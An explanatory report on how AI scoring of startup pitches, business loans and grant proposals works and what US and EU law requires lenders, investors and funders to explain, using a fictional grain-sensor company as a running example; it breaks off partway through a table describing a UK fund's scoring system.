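# How AI assessments of startups and grant proposals are explained to founders and investors

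## How AI assesses ventures and proposals, and who reads the result

Investors, lenders and grant funders receive far more requests for money than they can meet, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the requests. The software uses what an applicant submits to produce an assessment, which includes a score, often a recommendation, and sometimes reasons. Most people who read the assessment did not help build the software, so they depend on explanations of how it scores applicants in general or why one applicant got a particular result.

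Venture capital (VC) firms buy shares in young companies with money from outside backers, lenders expect repayment with interest, crowdfunding platforms let many small investors back a company online, and foundations give money away under their own rules. The steps from document to decision are still much the same in all four settings, so one example is enough to show them.

### From pitch deck to decision

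Hollin Sensors, a fictional company, makes moisture sensors for grain silos. It is raising a seed round, usually a company's first substantial money from professional investors. Its founders, an agronomist and an engineer, have never run a company. They send a VC firm their pitch deck, a short slide presentation founders use to ask for money.

The software first turns the slides into facts, such as two founders, twelve pilot customers and a market worth $3 billion a year. This step can introduce errors. If only three of the twelve farms pay, and the founders put that in small type, the firm's database may record twelve customers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 practitioners at VC firms that make substantial use of AI. Many described converting decks, websites, founder profiles and application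 forms into comparable fields in one database.

Some systems also check the facts. Tech.eu's *Inside Startup Due Dil* (2026) describes a tool that Vlad Tislenko, a partner at the Ukrainian-focused firm SMRK VC, built for under €1,000. Nine AI agents each cover one area, such as the team, the market or the ownership structure, and a tenth plans the work and sends weak results back. The tool compares the founders' claims with public sources. In about ten minutes, it produces a report with citations and red, yellow and green flags. Tislenko says the tool quite often cannot verify the market size founders give.

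Next come the ratings. Criteria vary from firm to firm. Some of the firms that Hellmann and colleagues studied award founders points for seniority, for earlier exits (profitable sales or listings of a previous company), for a place in an accelerator or for well-regarded backers. One firm leaves founders' characteristics out altogether because it considers them too noisy. Suppose that the firm assessing Hollin uses four criteria and gives half the weight to the team:

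| Criterion | Rating (0–10) | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 4 | 50% | 20 |
| Product | 8 | 20% | 16 |
| Early sales | 6 | 20% | 12 |
| Market | 7 | 10% | 7 |
| Total | | 100% | 55 |

A weighted sum lets a good product make up for a weak team, but some other rules do not. The critical factor assessment, a Canadian framework for judging new ventures, is non-compensatory, meaning that a fundamental flaw in any of its eight factors is enough for a refusal. In *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, Katcharovski and Maxwell (2025) had language models grade those factors from transcripts of 600 pitches on the television programme *Shark Tank*. They then trained classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort cases, to predict from the grades whether the investors had made a deal. The best classifier was right 85% of the time. It derives the weights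 from investors' past decisions, so nobody sets them by hand.

The rule affects what an explanation must contain. Under a veto rule, "the team was too weak" can be the whole reason. When the rule adds up four scores, the team's weakness is one of four factors to explain. With a trained classifier, someone first has to work out which factors affected the result.

Finally, the firm applies a pass mark, say 60, and Hollin falls below it. Most of the data-driven firms Hellmann and colleagues interviewed use explicit thresholds like this to decide which companies go to human review. One firm's system takes in roughly a thousand leads a week and narrows them to a few dozen. Another firm estimates that only the top 5 to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention.

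Above the line, nearly all the firms allow only humans on the investment committee, which approves each deal. The interviews turned up two exceptions. One firm's committee consists of two partners and the model. Another firm invests without a committee when several models agree, but always on terms set in advance and never as the lead investor. Hollin is below the line, so a firm can truthfully state that humans make all its investment decisions even though no human has looked at Hollin.

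### Where such systems are in use

Figures on adoption are poor and measure different things. Ronco and Barontini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital operations*, found a marked rise in AI use among European VC firms since 2022, with screening as the most common application, but only 31 of the 458 investors they approached replied. The software vendor Juniper Square reports that VC is ahead of private equity and real estate in AI adoption, apparently at 86% of managers. That figure covers any use of AI, including writing letters to a fund's backers.

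PitchBook (2025), a data company, surveyed 116 investors who attended the Web Summit technology conference. The uses of AI they named most often were summarising due diligence material (34%) and finding deals (26%). Due diligence is the examination of a company before an investment. When asked what AI might one day replace completely, 41% named market research and trend analysis, and 22% expected no process to become fully automatic. None of these surveys gives the share of firms whose software scores companies against a pass mark. Hellmann and colleagues come closest to covering that practice, but they sought out heavy users and warn that their findings may not represent the industry.

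Grant funders have a plainer motive, a shortage of reviewers. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British research funder, applications have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth*. UKRI is giving researchers access to data on up to 2,000 proposals to test AI in peer review. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes one such project, worth about £200,000. It tests language models in four roles: screening out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, merging reviewers' opinions, and scoring proposals on single criteria such as originality.

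The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses software to flag biomedical grant proposals with little chance of success. Two human evaluators check each flag before the foundation rejects a proposal. The foundation's *Results of the Call* reports that evaluators confirmed 76 rejections among 714 proposals in one round. In another round, of 800 proposals, the foundation counted 78 confirmed rejections and one applicant who withdrew after being flagged. A press report quoted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives the same totals for the smaller round and adds that the algorithms flagged 122 proposals. If that figure is right, the evaluators overturned 46 flags, more than a third.

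The foundation has people review every proposal the software would reject, while a VC firm with a pass mark has people review only the companies that pass. Unless somebody audits the filter, nobody at the firm sees the companies it rejects by mistake. This difference probably matters more to applicants than whether the funder calls its process "human-led".

Lenders scored applicants with statistical formulas long before language models existed. Accelerators, which take groups of startups through a few months of training, choose startups from application forms and pitch decks, much as VC firms do. Crowdfunding platforms vet companies before listing them. The adoption figures above don't cover lenders, accelerators or crowdfunding platforms, so they can't be assumed to apply to these groups.

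### Three readers with different questions

Hollin's founders want to know why they scored 55, whether the software had its facts right, and what would change the result. They are best placed to answer the second question, since they know how many farms pay, but they can do so only if the assessment includes the facts the software extracted as well as the score.

An investor reading the same assessment wants to know how far to rely on it. Reasons help, but the investor also needs to know how often the system errs and on what sort of company. Over-reliance on automation was the most common worry in PitchBook's survey, at 26%, and Tislenko concedes that his own tool may make mistakes.

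Fund committees, regulators and courts form a third group of readers, who come to the assessment later, usually because something is in dispute. They want to know who decided and on what grounds. VC firms operate under relatively little regulatory oversight, as Hellmann and colleagues note, whereas a US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice. But VC firms still answer to their limited partners, the institutions and individuals whose money they invest, who expect traceable reasoning and a person who is accountable for it. Several firms that had explored letting AI cast an indicative vote in committee had trouble interpreting the votes and worried that the systems were too agreeable or too fragile to count as independent opinions.

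These interests can conflict. Some founders already rewrite their websites and profiles around the keywords they believe the software favours. Some investors see this as resourceful, while others have added checks to guard against it. A detailed answer to the founder's third question makes such rewriting easier, so firms have some reason to keep the answer vague.

### What makes an explanation a good one

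A *method description* explains how a system scores in general and is the same for every applicant, while a *case explanation* gives the reasons for one result. The rules for the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2026 healthcare research grants include both, although human experts do the scoring. In the first round of review, need and significance count for 20%, scientific proposal and methodology for 60%, and feasibility for 20%. Each project leader then receives a report that compares the proposal's performance with others in its category and comments on its strengths and weaknesses. The foundation compiles the selection committees' reports with the help of an AI tool and allows no appeals based on them.

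In Hollin's case, the column of weights is a method description. The founders could learn from it that the team counts for half, but not that their own team got a 4.

A case explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what actually affected the score. For Hollin, a faithful explanation would be that the team rating was low because neither founder had an earlier exit or a well-known backer. An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "First-time founders often underestimate how slowly farmers buy" is plausible, but nothing in the table depends on how slowly farmers buy. A statement has *source support* if the source it cites backs it. For example, a report's statement that the grain sensor market is worth $900 million has source support if it cites an industry study with that figure.

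An explanation can be convincing and well cited without being faithful to how the software reached its rating. Suppose the software assessing Hollin gives its market a 7, based on the founders' figure of $3 billion. A separate step then checks the deck against public sources, finds the industry study, and writes a case explanation saying that Hollin did not pass because its market is less than a third of the size claimed, even though the study played no part in the rating. An investor would accept this explanation, since overstated markets are a familiar fault in pitch decks, and a fact-checker would find that the study exists and the number is correct.

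But the market figure was not why Hollin fell short of 60. The check came after the scoring and did not affect it. The market rating was Hollin's second best, and raising it to 10 would lift the total only to 58. One more point for the team would have been enough to reach 60. The founders will now spend a month on their market slide, though correcting it can only lower their score. The investor does not learn that the system marked down the two founders for being first-time founders, which a seed investor might well want to overrule.

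To find this kind of error, somebody has to change the inputs or look inside the calculation and see whether the score moves as the explanation implies, because checking citations cannot reveal it.

An assessment is *interpretable* if its reader can tell what drove it and use that knowledge correctly. Hollin's score is interpretable to an investor who knows that half of it rests on the founders' track record and therefore discounts the score when judging newcomers. Interpretability depends on the reader, so a table that the investor can interpret may be useless to the agronomist, who does not know what counts as a track record.

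### Why events seldom expose a bad reason

Venture investing offers few chances to discover that the reason behind a prediction was wrong, whereas in many fields such predictions would eventually fail and expose the error. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) gives the best view of this problem, using the complete deal records of one early-stage Chicago firm. Between 2015 and 2021 the firm considered 8,815 deals, scored 366 of them by hand on team, market, product and exit prospects, and invested in 114.

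Large successes were rare even among the companies the firm backed. By March 2024, 32% of them had raised at least $10 million in venture funding, which Jang and Kaplan treat as a clear sign of progress, and 4% had raised at least $50 million. Among the companies in its home region that the firm never scored, 7% reached $10 million. If the firm had rejected one of these unscored companies, the rejection would look right about 93% of the time, whatever reason the firm gave. If Hollin closes in two years, its closure will seem to confirm the remark about the market, just as it would have seemed to confirm a remark about the logo.

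Results also come slowly and are hard to interpret. None of the companies had gone public by the time of the study, and about 42% of the unscored ones still appeared to be operating, so their outcomes were not yet known. Funding raised is sometimes a poor proxy for success. For example, one company in the portfolio raised less than $1 million and then sold for almost 70 times the firm's investment.

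An investor usually never learns what became of the companies it turned down. Jang and Kaplan had to reconstruct the histories of declined companies from PitchBook's database, and assumed that any company missing from it had raised nothing. The firm they studied scored and declined companies in its region, and 61% of these went on to raise at least $1 million. A firm that trains software on its own portfolio leaves such companies out of the training data.

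Jang and Kaplan also give a possible example of a reason that experience had not corrected. The companies the firm backed had their largest lead over those it scored and declined in their team ratings. But the team rating did not predict which companies would raise $10 million or more, while the product rating did. Jang and Kaplan say this is consistent with investors giving the team too much weight. The evidence is not conclusive, because it comes from one firm with few big winners, and the team rating no longer had a clear effect on the firm's choices once they allowed for industry and timing. Even this tentative finding required up to eight years of outcome data. Software that learns from investors' choices, as Katcharovski and Maxwell's does, would copy any such bias and still score well for accuracy, because it is tested on agreement with the investors.

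Grant screening has the same gap. According to Briefly, only 34 of the 638 proposals that went on to peer review in the smaller "la Caixa" round won funding, so almost any proposal the software removed would probably have lost anyway. It would be more useful to know how many of the 46 rescued proposals won funding.

Longer follow-up is possible. Katcharovski and Maxwell cite a study that traced 561 ventures for five years after human experts had graded them with the critical factor assessment. The grades predicted success with 80.9% accuracy, but the study didn't test whether the reasons for them were right. A VC firm that tested its own software this way would probably have changed the software before the results came in.

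## What the law requires an explanation to contain

A founder can seldom wait for events to show whether the reason for a refusal was right, and may not have been given a reason at all. Whether anyone has to give one depends mostly on the kind of money the founder asked for. US lenders must give specific reasons when they turn down a business. In the European Union (EU), individuals can demand an explanation of certain automated decisions, but it is unclear how far that right applies when the software has scored a company. Public grant funders often have to give reasons because they are public bodies. Private investors who decline to buy shares usually do not have to give any.

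### Loan refusals in the United States

Suppose that Hollin Sensors, the fictional maker of grain-silo sensors, applies to an American bank for a loan and fails the bank's automated score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles Hollin to an *adverse action notice*. BankersOnline's *Part 1002* defines adverse action to include refusing roughly the sum or the terms that the applicant asked for. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the detailed duties and covers business loans as well as consumer ones.

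How much the bank must tell Hollin without being asked depends on Hollin's revenue. If Hollin took in $1 million or less in its last financial year, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the bank to tell Hollin its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The bank must also either state its specific reasons or tell Hollin that Hollin has 60 days to request them, and must answer a request within 30 days. The bank may announce the decision orally, and may disclose the right to reasons when Hollin applies. The same rules cover applications for credit to start a business, so they also protect founders with no revenue.

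Above $1 million, the bank only has to tell the business its decision within a reasonable time. It must give written reasons if the business asks for them in writing within 60 days, but it doesn't have to mention that right. The lighter rule also applies to applicants of any size seeking trade credit, where a supplier lets a customer pay later, or credit connected with factoring, the sale of unpaid invoices. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year can meet all these duties orally.

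The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A bank breaks the rule if it writes only that Hollin missed the pass mark or failed the bank's internal standards. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of a car was a principal factor in lowering the score, the notice must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB accepts several methods of identifying the principal reasons, such as comparing the applicant with others who narrowly passed. It considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help.

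Regulation B therefore legally requires lenders to give faithful explanations. If the VC firm that marked Hollin down for its team had been a lender, it could not legally have blamed the size of Hollin's market. When a lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons it gives must come from the stage at which the application failed. If Hollin fails the automated score, the bank has to name factors used in the score. If Hollin passes the score but a loan officer refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the software also counted the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses the application, the bank must give reasons from both stages.

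A notice can be accurate and still give the applicant very little information. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Hollin's notice could consist only of the words "experience of owners". The founders would learn which factor hurt them, but not whether the bank wanted five years in the trade or a previous company, nor how close they came. The bank also need not list the facts its software extracted, so if the software missed a founder's earlier business, the notice would give only a hint of the mistake.

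A bank that used a founder's personal credit report may owe a further disclosure under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, including up to four key factors behind the credit score (or five, if the number of recent inquiries is one of them). These factors explain the score and do not replace the bank's reasons for refusing the loan.

Two CFPB circulars explained how these duties apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders using AI that they could tick a reason on the bureau's sample form only if it accurately and specifically identified the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

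The circulars interpreted Regulation B, and withdrawing them did not change its text. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended effective 21 July 2026, keeps its section on notifications. A lender that uses a machine-learning model therefore has the same written duty as in 2023, but less reason to expect the bureau to enforce it.

Regulators and the public will also learn less about why lenders refuse small businesses. A 2023 rule would have made lenders report their reasons for denials to the CFPB. The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed denial reasons from the required data, along with loan pricing and three other items. It also requires reports only from lenders that make at least 1,000 covered loans in each of two consecutive years, up from 100, and only on businesses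 with revenue of $1 million or less. Lenders must comply by 1 January 2028, according to the CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking* page.

Community groups had objected that denial reasons help to reveal discrimination and gaps in access to credit. The CFPB agreed that the data could be useful, but expected it to add little to the record of lenders' decisions and saw a risk to applicants' privacy. It pointed out that applicants can already get the reasons through adverse action notices. But Hollin's notice describes only Hollin's refusal, so nobody can tell from it whether the bank gives "experience of owners" as a reason to women more often than to men with similar records.

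*Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), by the GAO, Congress's audit office, summarises the CFPB's cost analysis. The bureau expected lenders to save $166 million to $181 million a year, but acknowledged that having less data for fair-lending enforcement may cost small businesses something. A second rule issued in 2026, summarised by KPMG (2026), takes the view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unintentional discriminatory effects. On that reading, an applicant has to show that the lender meant to discriminate, and the lender's stated reasons are among the few clues the applicant will have.

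### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals and places duties on *controllers*, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A controller relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

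Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires the controller, on request, to give a person "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision covered by Article 22, as well as its significance and expected consequences. Article 12 gives the controller one month to answer, with up to two more for complex requests.

For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant describing the method or explaining the individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The company sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".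 According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received showed very good credit standing, so it could not have explained why the operator turned her down.

The CJEU held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must cover both how the mechanism works and what it produced in her case. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one the operator relied on.

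Handing over the algorithm is not enough either, because the CJEU requires an explanation to be concise and intelligible. The court ruled out both a complex formula on its own and a description of every step in the process. The person must be able to understand which of her data the software used, and the controller must explain this even if the software is complex. A scoring table like Hollin's, with four ratings and four weights, could serve as part of an explanation, but a file of millions of model parameters could not, even though it describes the calculation more completely.

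According to the CJEU's judgment, a national court could find an explanation sufficiently clear if it tells the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*. For Hollin, it might state that one more point for the team would have lifted the score to the pass mark, and that the team would have earned that point if either founder had previously sold a company. The founders would learn much more from this than from "experience of owners". The CJEU did not require this form, so controllers may explain decisions in other ways.

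CK also wanted to check what the company told her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that she receive the data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also proposed giving her a list of other scores that the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposal. It ruled that when a controller believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the controller must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

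Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires access and secrecy to be weighed case by case. A scoring company can therefore no longer refuse to explain a score merely by citing trade secrets. But an official may well be the one who compares the explanation with the company's software, and the applicant will have to trust the official's answer.

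### When the score is about a company

Whether Hollin's founders have the same right as CK is open to argument, because they applied on behalf of a company, while she applied for a phone contract in her own name.

The requirement of an automated decision is probably the easier one to meet. Hollin fell below the VC firm's pass mark, so software alone decided the outcome. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit bureau, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score. So the duty to explain may fall on an outside supplier of scores, as it fell on Dun & Bradstreet rather than on the phone operator.

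The harder question is whether the decision was about the founders or only their company. In the founders' favour, the GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Software that awards points for seniority and earlier company sales profiles founders in this way, and in Hollin's case the result makes up half the score. The CJEU also read "logic involved" to cover the use of personal data together with other data, so adding figures about the grain market should not exempt the calculation. And if putting a company's name on the report were enough to remove the right to an explanation, controllers could profile founders without explaining how.

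The firm has good arguments that Article 22 does not apply. The GDPR protects natural persons, and its recital 14 excludes data about companies, such as Hollin's sales and market. Article 22 also requires an effect on the person whose data the controller used, but the investor's decision was about a company: it declined to buy shares in Hollin. The founders may suffer badly from that, but so may Hollin's employees, and nobody thinks each of them can demand an explanation. If Article 22 did apply, the pass mark itself would be unlawful unless the firm fitted one of the three exceptions, and a court might hesitate to reach that result for investments in companies.

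The founders' case is strongest where the person and the business are hard to separate. A sole trader's credit score rates a person, as does the score a bank gives a founder who guarantees a company loan. For an incorporated startup, a court could recognize a partial right, under which the firm would have to explain the team rating and what it contributed, but not the market rating. The judgment neither requires nor rules out this compromise.

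Even if Article 22 does not apply, founders, like anyone else, may ask a controller for the personal data it holds about them, including when a human made the decision. The CJEU confirmed that this right extends to a credit profile the controller generated. A team rating of 4, derived from two founders' careers, is arguably their personal data too. By making a request, the founders could see the rating and the facts behind it and have a missing job or company sale added, but they would not necessarily learn that the team counted for half.

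A company that applies for a loan from an EU bank has a clearer right to an explanation. Article 431 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU's main rulebook on bank capital, requires banks to explain their rating decisions on request to small businesses and other corporate loan applicants, in writing if the applicant asks. The article sets no deadline and does not list what the explanation must contain. It applies to banks, so it does not help a startup that borrows from an online lender without a banking licence, or one that seeks investment.

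### The AI Act and what the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU's AI Act provides another right to an explanation, which applies even when a human is involved in the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand an explanation from the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, when it bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 sets no deadline, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

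If a loan officer looked at an applicant's file for only ten seconds, the bank could still argue under the GDPR that the officer made the decision. That argument is harder to make under Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers decisions the bank makes on the basis of the system's output.

The AI Act's right to an explanation covers only systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. The entry closest to business finance concerns the creditworthiness of natural persons, as the contents of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm. The law firm William Fry notes that a system which evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does. A bank that scores a founder as guarantor could therefore owe that founder an explanation, but would not if it scored only the company's accounts.

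The Annex III entry on public benefits does not cover innovation grants to companies, such as one to a sensor company, either. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes that entry as covering public authorities' use of AI to judge eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page justifies the entry by the effect on people's livelihoods. Annex III has no entry for equity investment.

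Some listed systems do not count as high-risk. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, points to the exceptions in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Software that only converts a loan application into database fields might qualify. The exceptions do not cover systems that profile individuals, so a system that scores a guarantor's credit would still count as high-risk.

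In the summer of 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates on which parts of the AI Act apply. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Those sections classify high-risk systems, set technical requirements for them, and set out the main duties of the organisations that make and use them.

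It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. It is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so read literally it seems to. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the EU postponed the rules that make it high-risk. A deployer can argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet cover any. The applicant can reply that the legislators postponed other provisions but not this one. Given this uncertainty, a founder seeking an explanation in late 2026 would do better to start with the GDPR.

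### What crowdfunding platforms must tell investors

The most detailed EU rules on explaining business scores protect the people who put up the money. A platform that gives crowdfunding projects a credit score must describe its method to investors under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/358* (2024), which is in force. The description must be accurate, current, easy to read and clearly separate from advertising. Article 2 of the regulation lists its contents:

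| Subject | What the platform must disclose |
|---|---|
| Model | Whether it is statistical, judgement-based, automated or of another type; whether an outside company built it |
| Controls | Whether governance arrangements exist for the model; how the platform monitors the quality of its results |
| Data sources | Project owner, credit registers, public sources or others |
| Financial factors | How the method uses profitability, cash flow, debt and solvency, credit history, and collateral or guarantees |
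| Non-financial factors | How it uses economic conditions, competition, and the owner's experience and reputation |
| Weights | The weight of each factor and the measures used for it |
| Financial crime | How the score takes account of money laundering and terrorist financing risks |
| Results | For each step on the scale: credit rating, probability of default, meaning in words, and whether the platform accepts the project |
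| Changes | How often the platform updates scores; whether and when staff correct automated scores by hand |
| Use | How the result affects the maximum size and length of the loan |

The platform must also tell investors when a change of method materially alters the results, and how reliable the owner's figures are if they come from unaudited accounts. The Commission had AI in mind when it wrote in the preamble that newer scoring techniques may help small firms without a long credit history, but that their complexity can leave investors knowing much less than the platform.

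Most of this describes the method. An investor learns how much weight the platform gives an owner's experience, and that a certain step on the scale means, for example, a 4% chance of default. Article 2 does not require the platform to explain why Hollin was placed on that step. The default probabilities are still useful because investors can later compare them with how many loans actually failed. The VC firm told neither Hollin nor its own partners anything that could be checked in this way.

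The requirement to state weights fits a scorecard better than a trained classifier. In a model that learns from thousands of past loans, the effect of the owner's experience may depend on the size of the debt or the state of the industry, so no single percentage would describe it. A platform can publish average importance figures, but an investor who reads them as fixed weights will misjudge unusual projects. Article 2 lists automated models among the permitted types but does not explain how to state their weights.

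These rules concern loans. The regulation refers throughout to defaults, repayments and loan terms, and a forecast of whether a startup's shares will gain value is not a credit score. Platforms that offer shares fall under the broader European crowdfunding regulation, Regulation 2020/1503. They must give investors a key investment information sheet for each offer, and any information they publish about their project selection criteria must be fair, clear and not misleading. A platform that ranks share offers with AI must not misdescribe the ranking, but no rule like Article 2 requires it to publish the model type, the weights or a record of errors. Investors in shares are therefore entitled to less detail about the score than lenders, even though they can lose everything and have no repayment schedule to monitor.

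### What public grant funders owe applicants

Public funders' duties come from administrative law, which mostly predates the use of AI in screening. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. Under the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs spending from the EU budget, the institution must tell grant applicants the outcome in writing and give reasons for any rejection, normally within six months of the closing date. EU courts expect the institution to show its reasoning clearly enough for the applicant to understand it and for a court to review it. A total score without comments is unlikely to meet that test.

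National funders follow their own country's law, so two founders with the same project could receive very different letters from neighbouring governments. German administrative procedure law generally requires an authority to give the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision. French law requires reasons for refusing a benefit that applicants have a right to if they meet the conditions, but few competitive grants fit that description.

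In the United States, section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to give prompt notice when they deny a written request in an agency proceeding. They must also briefly state the grounds, unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one. A funder could dispute that a competitive grant round is such a proceeding, and even if it is, a very short statement could be enough. In practice, the large science funders have long given applicants more explanation than this. The National Science Foundation sends applicants their reviews without the reviewers' names, and the National Institutes of Health sends a summary that includes the reviewers' critiques.

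None of these provisions expressly requires a funder to disclose that software screened the proposal. This matters if a model ranks a proposal near the bottom and the panel then writes ordinary comments to justify leaving it there. The applicant would receive reasons that the panel might sincerely believe, but neither would know how much the ranking had influenced the result. An individual researcher in the EU could ask about the software's role under the GDPR, provided the decision was automated enough for its rules on automated decisions to apply.

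Private foundations are generally exempt from these legal requirements. The "la Caixa" Foundation sends its healthcare research applicants a report because its own rules promise one, and it could stop next year without a change in the law.

### One founder, three refusals

Suppose Hollin's agronomist spends a spring trying to raise money for the company, which has revenue under $1 million. A bank refuses the company a loan, a public agency refuses it a grant, and a VC firm declines to buy shares after the firm's software scores the company below the pass mark.

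| Who refuses | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The decision within 30 days, with the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to ask for them | An explanation of the rating decision if the company asks; no fixed deadline |
| Public grant funder | For a federal agency, prompt notice and a brief statement of grounds, if section 555(e) applies | For an EU institution, the outcome and reasons in writing, normally within six months of the closing date; national law for other funders |
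| VC firm | No general duty to give reasons | No general duty to give reasons; the founder can request her own personal data, and might win an explanation of an automated refusal |

The VC firm has none of these duties because each depends on a relationship it does not have with the founder. It is not offering credit, so Regulation B and the bank rules do not apply. It is not a public authority, and Annex III of the AI Act does not list its software. Ordinary contract law lets the firm decline to buy shares in Hollin without saying why.

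That freedom does not include a right to discriminate. In the United States, for example, a civil rights law called section 1981 forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. But a founder who suspects discrimination usually has only a polite email about "fit" to start from, while a rejected borrower has a list of factors that the lender is legally required to state accurately.

### Whether investors should owe reasons too

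Founders have much the same interest as borrowers in correcting a mistaken assessment. If the software overlooks a company that Hollin's engineer once sold, she is the person most likely to notice, but only if someone shows her the record. The investor will rarely learn of the error from later events. A duty to give reasons would also make firms find out what affects their scores. Many might want to know this anyway, but having to write an accurate letter would give them a stronger reason to find out.

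Experience with lending suggests that the burden of explaining decisions is manageable. American lenders have sent adverse action notices for decades, and Regulation B limits the work involved. Lenders need to name only a few factors, many can wait until an applicant asks for the reasons, and the smallest can give them orally.

Investors can answer that they make a different sort of choice from a bank's. A bank offers many customers a similar product and mainly wants to know whether each will repay. A VC firm picks a handful of companies to work with for years, and may turn down a good one because it already has a stake in a competitor. Volume is another argument against the duty, since a firm that takes in a thousand leads a week would have to write a great many letters. Software can also pick up leads from websites and databases, and it would make no sense to explain a refusal to a founder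 who never applied.

The letters might also be useless. A firm worried about lawsuits would choose the safest true wording, such as "stage of company", which fits almost every startup. More detailed letters would help founders rewrite their websites to suit the software. Investors often add that a disappointed founder can go to another firm. That is a good answer only if firms judge startups differently, which they may not do if many of them buy the same scoring software.

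A narrower duty would address several of these objections. It could cover only founders who submitted an application, only on request, and only where a score kept the application from reaching a person. The firm would have to provide the facts its software recorded and the few factors that mattered most. It could still refuse applications, and it would not have to defend a partner's hunch about the founders' chemistry. Vague wording would remain a problem, but founders who see the recorded facts could dispute them specifically.

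It is difficult to decide when the duty to explain should begin. If it applies only when no human is involved, a firm can pay an assistant to click through several hundred rejected companies an hour and then report that a person reviewed every one. To prevent this, legislators have to attach the duty to the firm's use of the score, as they did in Article 86.

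## Scores built so that their reasons can be read off

A firm can explain its scores most easily if it uses a scoring rule that people can read. Hollin's score of 55 came from such a rule. Anyone with the four ratings and four weights can redo the sum and see how much the team rating lowered the score. The rule provides the case explanation, so nobody has to write one afterwards.

Weighted rubrics, decision trees, lists of yes-or-no questions and short computer programs can all produce scores that readers can trace back to their reasons. But in most venture systems built on them, a language model reads the application and supplies the ratings or answers that determine the score. Even readers who can follow the calculation often cannot tell why the model gave those ratings or answers.

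### A weighted rubric at a UK fund manager

Sapphire Capital Partners, which manages early-stage funds in the UK, screens pitch decks with a system called DealsFlow. A language model reads and rates each deck, and ordinary code combines the ratings and can lower them but not raise them (Tang and Carson, *DealsFlow*, 2026).

The software first gathers outside evidence by looking up the company at Companies House (the UK company register) and running up to ten web searches. The searches follow a fixed template, so the model cannot tailor them to support an answer it has already begun to write. The model then rates each of six categories from 0 to 100.

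| Category | Weight | What the model judges | Ceiling without outside evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1.0 | Clarity and ambition | No |
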